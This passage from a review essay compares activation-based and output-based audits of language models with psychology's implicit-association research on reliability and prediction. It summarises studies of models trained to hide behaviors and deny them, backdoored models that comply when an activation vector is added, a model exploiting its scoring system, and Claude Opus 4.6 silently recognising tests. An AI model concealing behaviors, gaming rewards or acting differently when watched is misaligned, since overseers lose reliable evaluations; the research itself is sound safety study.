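An even earlier forecast would predict the effect of fine-tuning before it begins. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempted this with data that looked harmless but changed a model's preferences. For each layer, they averaged the original model's activations at the last token of every training example. They then added this average, *f*, to the activations while the original model answered test questions:

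a_new = a + α · f

The number α sets the strength of the change. The model's answers under this change are the forecast, so the method uses activations to simulate training but takes its prediction from outputs. In the table of results for Qwen3-14B, the first four rows give the share of answers naming a particular favorite, and the others give the share of unsafe answers to attack prompts.

| Behavior and training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
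|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite animal: panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Favorite place: the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Favorite leader: Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Favorite place: New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Unsafe answers: harmless instructions on safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Unsafe answers: harmless instructions on other topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Unsafe answers: secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
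| Unsafe answers: insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. For unsafe answers, they correctly predicted an increase every time but missed the final rate by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast that training would change nothing.

Even these results somewhat overstate how well the method forecasts, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, while someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which value to choose. Still, the researchers had removed visible clues to the four preferences from the training data, and a keyword search and GPT-4o found no sign of those preferences. The panda and UK forecasts therefore suggest that a model's activations can reflect patterns in a dataset that a reader would miss.

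### Why vulnerability is not a forecast

Some audits change a model's activations to test how easily its safe behavior breaks down. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three small open models to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when someone added a particular small vector to their activations at a middle layer.

Ordinary audits did not distinguish these altered models from the originals. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and neither version was consistently easier to jailbreak. A probe trained on the original models separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both versions. But when the researchers searched for small activation changes that would make a model comply, they found them for 54% to 86% of prompts in the altered models, compared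 with 3% to 48% in the originals. Random changes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the behavior ordinary audits certify and the behavior an intervention can produce.

The gap is a serious concern for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can change its activations or train it further. During harmful fine-tuning, the altered models reached high compliance within five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25.

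But vulnerability to this kind of intervention doesn't predict ordinary behavior, because a user who can only send messages cannot add a vector to the model's activations. One of the original models complied with nearly half of the prompts under attack, although it normally refused such requests. The probe's result for the altered models was also correct for their ordinary behavior, since they were refusing. The intervention doesn't meet Ajzen and Fishbein's correspondence principle, because it measures behavior in a different context from the one a chatbot auditor usually wants to predict.

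The researchers don't claim that ordinary training produces such models or that prompts alone could exploit the weakness. They tried a text-based jailbreak on only one model, and it succeeded faster against the altered version, so the two kinds of vulnerability may be related.

### Unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6

Internal measures can also help auditors judge whether to trust the results of behavioral tests. Anthropic used them this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns an activation *h* into a short description *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

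error = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

The descriptions have to carry enough information to rebuild the activation, but this goal doesn't require every statement in them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that specific details in the descriptions were often wrong, while broad themes were more reliable, especially when they recurred over several tokens.

During the audit, the descriptions helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They repeatedly mentioned the foreign language well before the model used it, as if the user were a native speaker of that language. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The auditors already knew about the behavior, so the tool helped them find its cause rather than predict it.

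The researchers looked for awareness of being tested by generating descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as aware if any description indicated that the model recognized a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text. As expected, the measure rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested and fell when they weakened it. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

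The 5% line is approximate because the researchers based it on only 50 real coding conversations. The method flagged two of them, both about designing evaluations, so the true rate of such flags could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The method also missed some awareness that was plain from the text. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the model's remarks revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did, because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

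The audit therefore gave good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized tests without saying so. This is a reason to trust its test results less, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real. The researchers did not compare the awareness scores with the model's behavior after release.

### Forecasting from what models write

Output-based audits have limits too, because a test with a few thousand prompts can easily miss behavior that occurs once in a million conversations. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses may produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the probability that each prompt in a small sample produces the behavior, and use the most dangerous prompts to extrapolate to a larger sample.

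Their method assumes that, if *p* is the probability for the most dangerous prompt in a sample, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose *p* is 0.1% for the worst of 100 prompts and 1% for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

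Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions (from before the training that makes a model an assistant). When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could still use such a rough forecast to judge whether to expect a problem at all. To save computation, they mostly used the model's probability of giving one specific harmful answer instead of sampling whole responses. Both sets of prompts also came from the same source, so the test doesn't cover changes in how people use a model after release.

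The OpenAI method of replaying past conversations deals with that problem more directly. Overall, it did no better than assuming that each rate of misconduct would stay the same, but it was more useful when rates changed. When a rate rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the types of disallowed content they could compare, their method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had previously caused trouble.

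Replaying conversations can also reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to test for. An automated review of the replayed conversations for GPT-5.1 would have found its misuse of the browser as a calculator, but the researchers ran this review after the release, so it was not a forecast. The behavior was also fairly common, whereas a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

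### Asking models about themselves

Questionnaires are much easier to run, but models' answers predict their behavior poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five consistent groups. Contreras compared these with 151 people's ratings of the models' responses to ordinary prompts.

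The average correlation between self-description and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The 2009 meta-analysis found a considerably higher correlation, 0.361, for explicit measures in people. For guardedness, which covers caution and refusal, the correlation was −0.14, although people rated this trait the most consistently. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

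Contreras also found that using language models as judges can make self-reports look better than they are. The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against language-model judges might wrongly conclude that it worked.

A more detailed questionnaire may still detect a change that a simple choice misses. Three of the harmful models that Weckauff and colleagues trained had always chosen the description of a well-behaved system. But on a broader self-assessment, from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned), they scored 0.28 to 0.41, while the original model scored 0.04. A developer who compared the scores before and after training would have noticed the difference.

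The same study reports a preliminary finding that, in every model, the direction in activation space associated with harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with self-assessment. An internal measure of how a model describes itself could therefore miss harmful behavior, just as the model's written self-description does.

### Internal and output-based audits compared

The most direct comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which uses 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

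With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used only the audited model's outputs. They had a second model write many varied prompts, ran them on the audited model and returned the answers. The success rate rose to 58.0% with a version that had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format.

The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, but it led some models to admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The investigator wasted time on these false leads.

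Some internal tools helped uncover particular behaviors. With chat alone, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded eight times with sparse autoencoder features and 14 times with an activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two of the output-based tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a more favorable result with one model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. AI investigators using a natural language autoencoder could identify this as the underlying cause of the model's bad habits without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. However, the autoencoder did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits.

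Two other studies help explain why the results vary. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow a hidden decision rule and controlled whether the models explained their decisions honestly. When the explanations were honest, questioning the models predicted new decisions at least as well as every internal method, so internal methods could do better only when explanations were missing or misleading. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases. All three internal tools helped uncover racial bias, but steering the activations made age bias harder to find.

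In all these audits, researchers had planted the misbehavior. Karvonen and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether a tool that helps in such cases would also help with behavior that arises naturally. In their tests on such natural behavior, tools for reading activations did not improve predictions made from the transcript.

No study appears to have tested whether internal or output-based audits of the same models better predict how those models behave after release. The audits of planted behaviors tested whether an investigator could identify a behavior the model already had, but not whether they could predict how often it would occur in use. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against real conversations after release but did not test an internal measure.

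## Does the same measurement give the same result twice?

An audit score is a poor guide to a model's later behavior if repeating the audit the next day would give a different score. Psychologists therefore check a test's reliability as well as its predictions, and they have two main ways of checking reliability.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores the first and second time they take a test. Internal consistency is how well the parts of a test agree with one another in a single sitting, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement).

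The parts of a test can agree with each other without the total staying stable over time, and the total can be stable without the parts agreeing. Answers to ten questions about a person's mood today may agree closely and still give a very different total next week. A score that added a person's house number to their shoe size would hardly change in a week, even though the two numbers are unrelated.

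### The IAT's two reliabilities

The IAT has good internal consistency but only moderate test-retest reliability. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) pooled 331 samples of people who had taken implicit tests. The table gives its averages for the IAT and four related tests. The brief IAT is shorter, and the single-category IAT concerns one group instead of two. In evaluative priming, people see a face just before a word, and the test measures how much the face speeds up or slows down their judgment of whether the word is pleasant.

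| Test | Internal consistency | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Brief IAT | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Single-category IAT | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Evaluative priming | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The IAT's retest figure comes from 58 estimates, but those for the affect misattribution procedure and the single-category IAT come from only seven each.

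*Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) compared implicit tests with questionnaires on the same topics. In two studies covering self-image, race and politics, the average correlation between first and second scores was 0.54 for the implicit tests and 0.75 for the questionnaires, although the two kinds of measure had similar internal consistency. Many psychologists had assumed that implicit attitudes would be more stable because they thought these attitudes came from early experience.

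If scores follow a normal distribution, a retest correlation of 0.50 means that a person who scores above the median once has a 67% chance of doing so again. At 0.75, the chance is 77%. Greenwald and Lai consider most implicit tests reliable enough for studying correlations in groups, but not for describing individuals. For example, an IAT that measured how strongly people associated themselves with death or suicide predicted the odds of a suicide attempt over the next six months. But they warn against using it to decide whether a particular person is about to attempt suicide.

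### A noisy test or a changing state?

The IAT's internal consistency implies that about 80% of the variation in its scores on a given day is systematic, but only about 50% persists to the next sitting. The 30-point difference could come from changes in attitudes or from something else about that day, such as tiredness or a trick for handling the keys.

Defenders of implicit measures, such as Jost and Moreau, prefer the first explanation. Moreau also suggested using implicit tests alongside questionnaires to separate passing states from lasting traits. Corneille and Gawronski replied that the two kinds of measure differ in so many ways that a gap between their scores would be very hard to interpret. They prefer comparing a questionnaire about how people feel now with one about how they usually feel. They seem right about the method, but their reply doesn't settle why IAT scores change.

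Contrary to Jost, *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (Replication Index, 2019) holds that the IAT measures stable characteristics, not states. If so, much of the change in scores between sittings is measurement error.

Some experimental evidence suggests that context affects how stable scores are. *The Effects of Acute and Chronic Construct Accessibility on the Temporal Stability* reports two studies that placed pictures behind the words and images in an IAT. In the first, scores on an anxiety IAT were more stable over two weeks when the background was relevant to anxiety, such as a snake. The second found a similar effect for racial attitudes. Holding the context steady apparently removed some of the variation, as one would expect if the scores partly reflect the situation.

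Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) tried to separate the two explanations directly. They reasoned that if a quantity is measured accurately on each occasion but differs between occasions, it is probably a changing state. If the measurement is inaccurate even on one occasion, a difference between occasions shows very little. They used six datasets in which 2,036 people had taken the race IAT twice, with gaps ranging from minutes to two years. The analysis had three steps:

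1. They used each person's correct and incorrect answers to estimate how often associations had driven the responses and how often the person had worked out the correct key.
2. They created artificial answers from known values and checked how well the same method recovered those values.
3. They compared people's estimates from the first and second tests.

The ability to find the correct key was fairly stable, and the method measured it well. The associations that the IAT is supposed to measure were unstable, but the method recovered them only moderately well. Elder and colleagues conclude that the associations could change with context, or could be stable but hard to measure. Most participants took the tests online, so the researchers didn't know whether the participants' surroundings had changed.

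### What unreliability does to a correlation

Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the effect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose an attitude and a behavior truly correlate at 0.50, the attitude test has a reliability of 0.50, and the record of behavior has a reliability of 0.70. The square root of 0.50 × 0.70 is about 0.59, so the measured correlation would be about 0.50 × 0.59, or 0.30.

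Differences in stability affect comparisons between implicit and explicit measures. With the stabilities of 0.54 and 0.75 above, an implicit test's correlation with later behavior would be about 15% smaller than a questionnaire's even if the underlying attitudes predicted behavior equally well. The IAT's overall correlation in the 2009 meta-analysis was 24% smaller, so lower stability might explain much of that difference but probably not all.

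Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. In the example, 0.30 divided by 0.59 gives roughly 0.50. This is a reasonable way to check whether an attitude is related to a behavior, but it doesn't make the test predict better. Someone who has only the test scores can explain 9% of the variation in recorded behavior, not the 25% that a true correlation of 0.50 would suggest.

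The correction also depends on which reliability the researcher chooses. With the same observed correlation of 0.30, using the IAT's internal consistency of 0.80 gives a corrected value of 0.40, while using its retest reliability of 0.50 gives 0.51. Using the retest figure counts any real change between sittings as error. That makes sense if researchers recorded behavior weeks after the test, but it would overcorrect if they did both on the same afternoon.

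In a small study, the corrected value can be almost meaningless. With 40 people, the median sample size in the meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.56. Dividing both ends by 0.59 widens the interval to −0.02 to 0.95. If a shared source of error, such as tiredness, affects both a person's test score and their recorded behavior, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

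Correcting for measurement noise can be more informative when measurements are repeated. *Implicit Attitude Measures* (Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji, 2001) measured racial attitudes four times, two weeks apart, using three implicit tests and a questionnaire. Correcting for inconsistency within each test made the scores more stable over time, and the three implicit tests then correlated substantially with one another. At least some of the apparent change in implicit attitudes was therefore noise.

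### What counts as a retest for a language model?

A model with fixed weights doesn't change between tests, unlike a person, who remembers the first test and has new experiences before the second. A researcher can also give the model exactly the same prompt again. If the arithmetic were exact, its activations at the end of the prompt would be identical, and so would any score computed from them.

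A retest of that kind reveals nothing about whether a probe can be trusted in use. It is more useful to repeat the measurement after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the computer or the exact wording of the prompt. A developer who retrains the probe or updates the model also needs to know whether old and new scores are comparable.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies the psychological definitions to language models and adds a third, parallel-forms reliability, the consistency of scores across prompts that mean the same thing. Models' written answers often lack this consistency. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In other studies, changes as small as extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage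 points.

A model's answers can also have good internal consistency without measuring any particular trait, because a model trained to be agreeable may endorse nearly every flattering statement about itself. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert."

Wording also affects internal measures. In Karne's experiments, softer phrasing lowered the harm signal. That drop is an error if the score is meant to detect harm, because the softer request was just as harmful. But the model answered the softer version after refusing the blunt one, so for predicting behavior, the lower score reflected a real change. The IAT dispute depends on the same distinction.

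### The same prompt on different hardware settings

A model's activations differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. Developers also choose how many digits to keep, and keeping fewer saves memory and time.

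Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this affects probes. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batches of 4, 8 or 16 texts and three number formats, ranging from bfloat16, which keeps two or three significant digits, to float32, which keeps about seven. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not, and tested each probe under settings other than those it was trained with. The probes read activations at the end of the prompt or at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any difference in their text came from rounding.

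Changing the settings never altered a probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt by more than 0.47 percentage points. Khatri also compared the verdicts of final-layer probes on the same example in two runs. The table shows how often the verdict changed when both runs had produced the same tokens at every point the study recorded, and how often it changed when they had not.

| Where the probe read | Verdicts changed, all cases | Same tokens | Different tokens | Correlation between scores |
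|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 1.000 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.990 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.978 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.961 |

The last column reports a form of test-retest reliability, measured across texts instead of people. Even its lowest value is far above the IAT's 0.50, but the comparison favors the probes because these retests used the same unchanged model. The retests still show that rounding is a very minor problem for a probe that reads the prompt.

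Most of the changed verdicts came from runs in which the model's text had also changed. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th token in 25%. A changed verdict may be correct when the text is different. When Khatri used float32 and changed only the batch size, none of the recorded tokens or the 201,960 verdicts changed.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the changes. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points, but the share of individual verdicts that changed was nearly nine times as large. About half changed in each direction (6,671 and 6,813), so their effects on accuracy mostly canceled out. This is fine for comparing probes on a benchmark, but users would notice if one server blocked a request that another allowed.

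These results may make safety monitors look more repeatable than they are. Sorting spam from ordinary messages is easy, and few cases lie close to the boundary. Safety probes run at much stricter thresholds on harder cases, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to rounding. In the study, the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate moved by at most 0.34 percentage points. The batches were also smaller than those on commercial servers.

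When Gemma ran in the float16 format, some activations grew larger than the format can represent, and 80% of the stored data became unusable. This kind of failure is easy to detect because it produces an error value instead of a slightly wrong score.

### New probes and new versions of a model

Developers want a retrained probe to give scores similar to the original's, but there is little good evidence on how often this happens. Khatri trained each probe only once. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, reported that some saved probes behaved very differently under newer software, but has since said that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

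Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide more useful evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a study of models trained to play historical characters. They first trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 300 answers written in the voice of a character such as Charles Darwin. Finally, they trained a new probe on each copy, using the same statements, and compared it with the original probe.

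For the Darwin copy, the old and new probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically (correlation 0.99). Across 30 characters, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions averaged about 0.97 at the layer compared. Light fine-tuning evidently changed the signal for truth very little.

This is a fairly easy retest, because both probes were trained on the same statements. Natarajan and colleagues found much larger differences between deception probes trained with different instructions. The correlation of 0.99 also comes from only one character.

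Scores can also shift while remaining highly correlated. Across the 30 fine-tuned copies, the original probe gave statements an average score of −1.24 and the new probes gave −1.61, which correspond to probabilities of truth of about 22% and 17%. If every score falls by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged and the correlation is perfect, but statements just above a fixed threshold drop below it. A developer who replaces a probe may therefore need to reset the threshold even when the new probe ranks cases in the same order.

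More extensive training moved the truth signal much further. At a later layer, the cosine similarity between old and new probes was 0.82 after the light fine-tuning, but 0.40 after a longer procedure that also trained the model to prefer in-character replies and describe itself as the character. After training that caused emergent misalignment, it was about 0.58. A saved probe may therefore be least reliable after the kinds of training that change a model most.

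The choice of probe affected one of the study's conclusions. After the longer character training, the new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that people in the character's era would have rejected, but the original probe did not. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested the models' behavior and found that they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model. This supports the new probes and suggests that an auditor relying on the original one would have missed a real change. The original and new probes both showed the scores of false beliefs typical of the era moving closer to those of true statements.

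When a score changes after fine-tuning, either the model has changed or the old probe no longer fits it. For a truth probe, researchers can check by training a new one with the same labeled statements, because fine-tuning doesn't change which statements are true. Checking a probe that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed takes more work. Its old labels describe what the previous version of the model did, so researchers have to run the new version and label its responses.

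### Behavior is unreliable too

The attenuation formula also includes the reliability of the criterion, here the model's behavior, which can be less repeatable than a probe's score. In Khatri's study, changing the batch size with bfloat16 altered 0.14% of probe verdicts at the end of the prompt, but 2.1% of the first tokens the models wrote. A probe's two possible answers are usually far apart, but a model has more than 100,000 possible tokens, and the top two are sometimes nearly tied. A different first token often doesn't change whether the model complies, so 2.1% is not an estimate of how often its behavior changed.

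Random sampling, which most chatbots use, is a much larger source of variation. Suppose a model answers half of a set of harmful requests 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A researcher runs each request *n* times and records the share answered. If V is the variance of the true probabilities *p*, and W is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the reliability of that record is:

reliability = V / (V + W/n)

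Here V is 0.04 and W is 0.17. With one response per request, the reliability is 0.19. Even an internal measure that gave the exact probability for every request would then correlate with the recorded behavior at √0.19, or 0.44. With ten responses per request, the reliability rises to 0.70 and the highest possible correlation to 0.84.

This makes some published correlations hard to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a statement's probe score predicted how firmly a role-playing model would defend it. They had the model assert a false claim that its character would have believed, then replied that many experts disagreed. The average correlation within a character was 0.21. Models defended about 7% of claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. But the researchers sampled only one exchange per claim. The weak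 correlation could mean that the probe missed most of what determines the model's response, or that a single response poorly reflects the model's tendency.

Noise can also bias a comparison between internal and output measures. In the example with the two groups of requests, a developer might try to predict the model's next response from one earlier response to the same request. The correlation would be 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the perfect internal measure. The internal measure would seem to contain information that is missing from the outputs. But the average of ten earlier responses would correlate with the next one at 0.37, and the average of 100 at 0.43, nearly matching the internal measure.

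## What should a validation study of an internal measure have to show?

A stable score still has to predict behavior. Researchers have adapted the Implicit Association Test for language software, using a system's internal numbers in place of response times. The adapted test's history is the closest precedent for activation measures, because many people relied on it before anyone checked whether it predicted the software's behavior.

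### An association test for word vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. In the older systems discussed here, a word has the same list in every sentence, whereas an activation also depends on the words before it.

In 2017 the computer scientists Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares two lists of target words, such as words about careers and families, with two lists of attribute words, such as male and female words. Each target word receives a score:

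association = average similarity to the male words − average similarity to the female words

Similarity here is cosine similarity. The test then compares the two lists of target words:

effect size = (average association of career words − average association of family words) / standard deviation of the associations of all target words

If the averages are 0.06 for career words and −0.02 for family words, and the standard deviation is 0.05, the effect size is 1.6. An effect size of zero means no difference, as with the IAT's D score.

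WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings reproduce associations found in people. Researchers later used it to predict whether software built on an embedding would be biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) call this change "a somewhat muddy logical journey" in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether WEAT could predict such bias.

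They tested it by training sets of embeddings, building an application on each, and measuring both the WEAT score and the application's errors. The applications either worked out which person a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the word vectors directly, and measured the scores and errors again.

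Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held up in all conditions. On the pronoun task, there was a moderate positive correlation for embeddings made with one method and none for those made with the other. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for one kind of error was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they removed sentences. So a developer who lowers an embedding's WEAT score can't assume that the finished application will be fairer.

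### Matching the words to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the test and the applications had often measured different biases. For example, one standard WEAT list tests whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, while the pronoun task tests whether software tends to match male pronouns with doctors and female pronouns with secretaries. They therefore took new word lists from each application's data and repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings. The table gives the range of correlations across the two kinds of embedding and several measures of error.

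| Application | Standard word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Ajzen and Fishbein's correspondence principle would predict the improvement on the pronoun task. Matching didn't help much with hate speech, perhaps because whether a message is hateful depends on more than the words in it. Although the correlation on the pronoun task was high, a WEAT score of zero didn't rule out bias there. An embedding with that score still produced an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences.

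The correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 may also be higher than a developer would find in practice. The researchers altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the matched lists, which created large differences in exactly the associations the test measured. Unaltered embeddings would probably differ less, and in more ways at once.

Some studies of language models have found similar results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that, for the same occupations, Llama 3 8B's gender biases after prompting were in the same direction as those in its word probabilities. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) computed a bias score from internal representations of concepts, and the score correlated positively with several output-based measures in two Gemma 2 models. Those measures were benchmark scores, so the study doesn't show that the internal score predicts behavior in use.

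### Association tests for chatbots

Developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders access to activations, so *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to need only a model's answers. A prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or groups after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for 14 school subjects. Five of the seven subjects it assigned to girls were in the humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to boys were sciences. The score adds these two shares and subtracts 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the strongest possible stereotype.

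GPT-4 had done well on standard bias benchmarks. When a question gave too little information to choose between two social groups, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. But the association test showed stereotypes in GPT-4 and seven other models from that period on 19 of the 21 topics. The models also made biased choices when dividing roles between two people. GPT-4 tended to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. The models refused 20% of these decision tasks and none of the association tasks.

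An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether GPT-4's associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

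However, the design made a correlation likely. GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word associations were already in the text when it made the decision. The decisions also closely resembled the association test. In one, the model had to choose which of two children, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful."

The association test also predicted decisions better than an embedding-based measure, but those embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-4's own activations would have predicted its decisions.

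### What newer models changed

These results come from old models, and later work has changed what the association scores seem to mean. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Training reduced its agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in word association tasks, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

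The increase may not mean that the model became more racist. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names typical of each group, the trained model's figure was 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. Tests on the smaller Llama 3 8B suggested that the trained version represented "black" mainly as a color in these prompts, while the untrained version represented both meanings about equally. So the question seems to have measured partly different things before and after training.

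Visible or hidden reasoning can also change the score. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' test to four model families on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. A score obtained in one setting may therefore describe the same model poorly in another.

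*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether a model's associations predict its decisions. It asked eight models to divide 100 points among the schools or universities a person might have attended, given a Chilean surname that suggests high or ordinary social status. In separate prompts, the models scored applications that were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status options 62.1 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, but its application scores differed by only 0.01 points. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but the largest difference in application scores relative to their spread, though this difference was still small.

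Across the eight models, the correlation between associations and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is wide enough to include a strong relationship in either direction. There was also little discrimination to predict, since in five of the models the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations.

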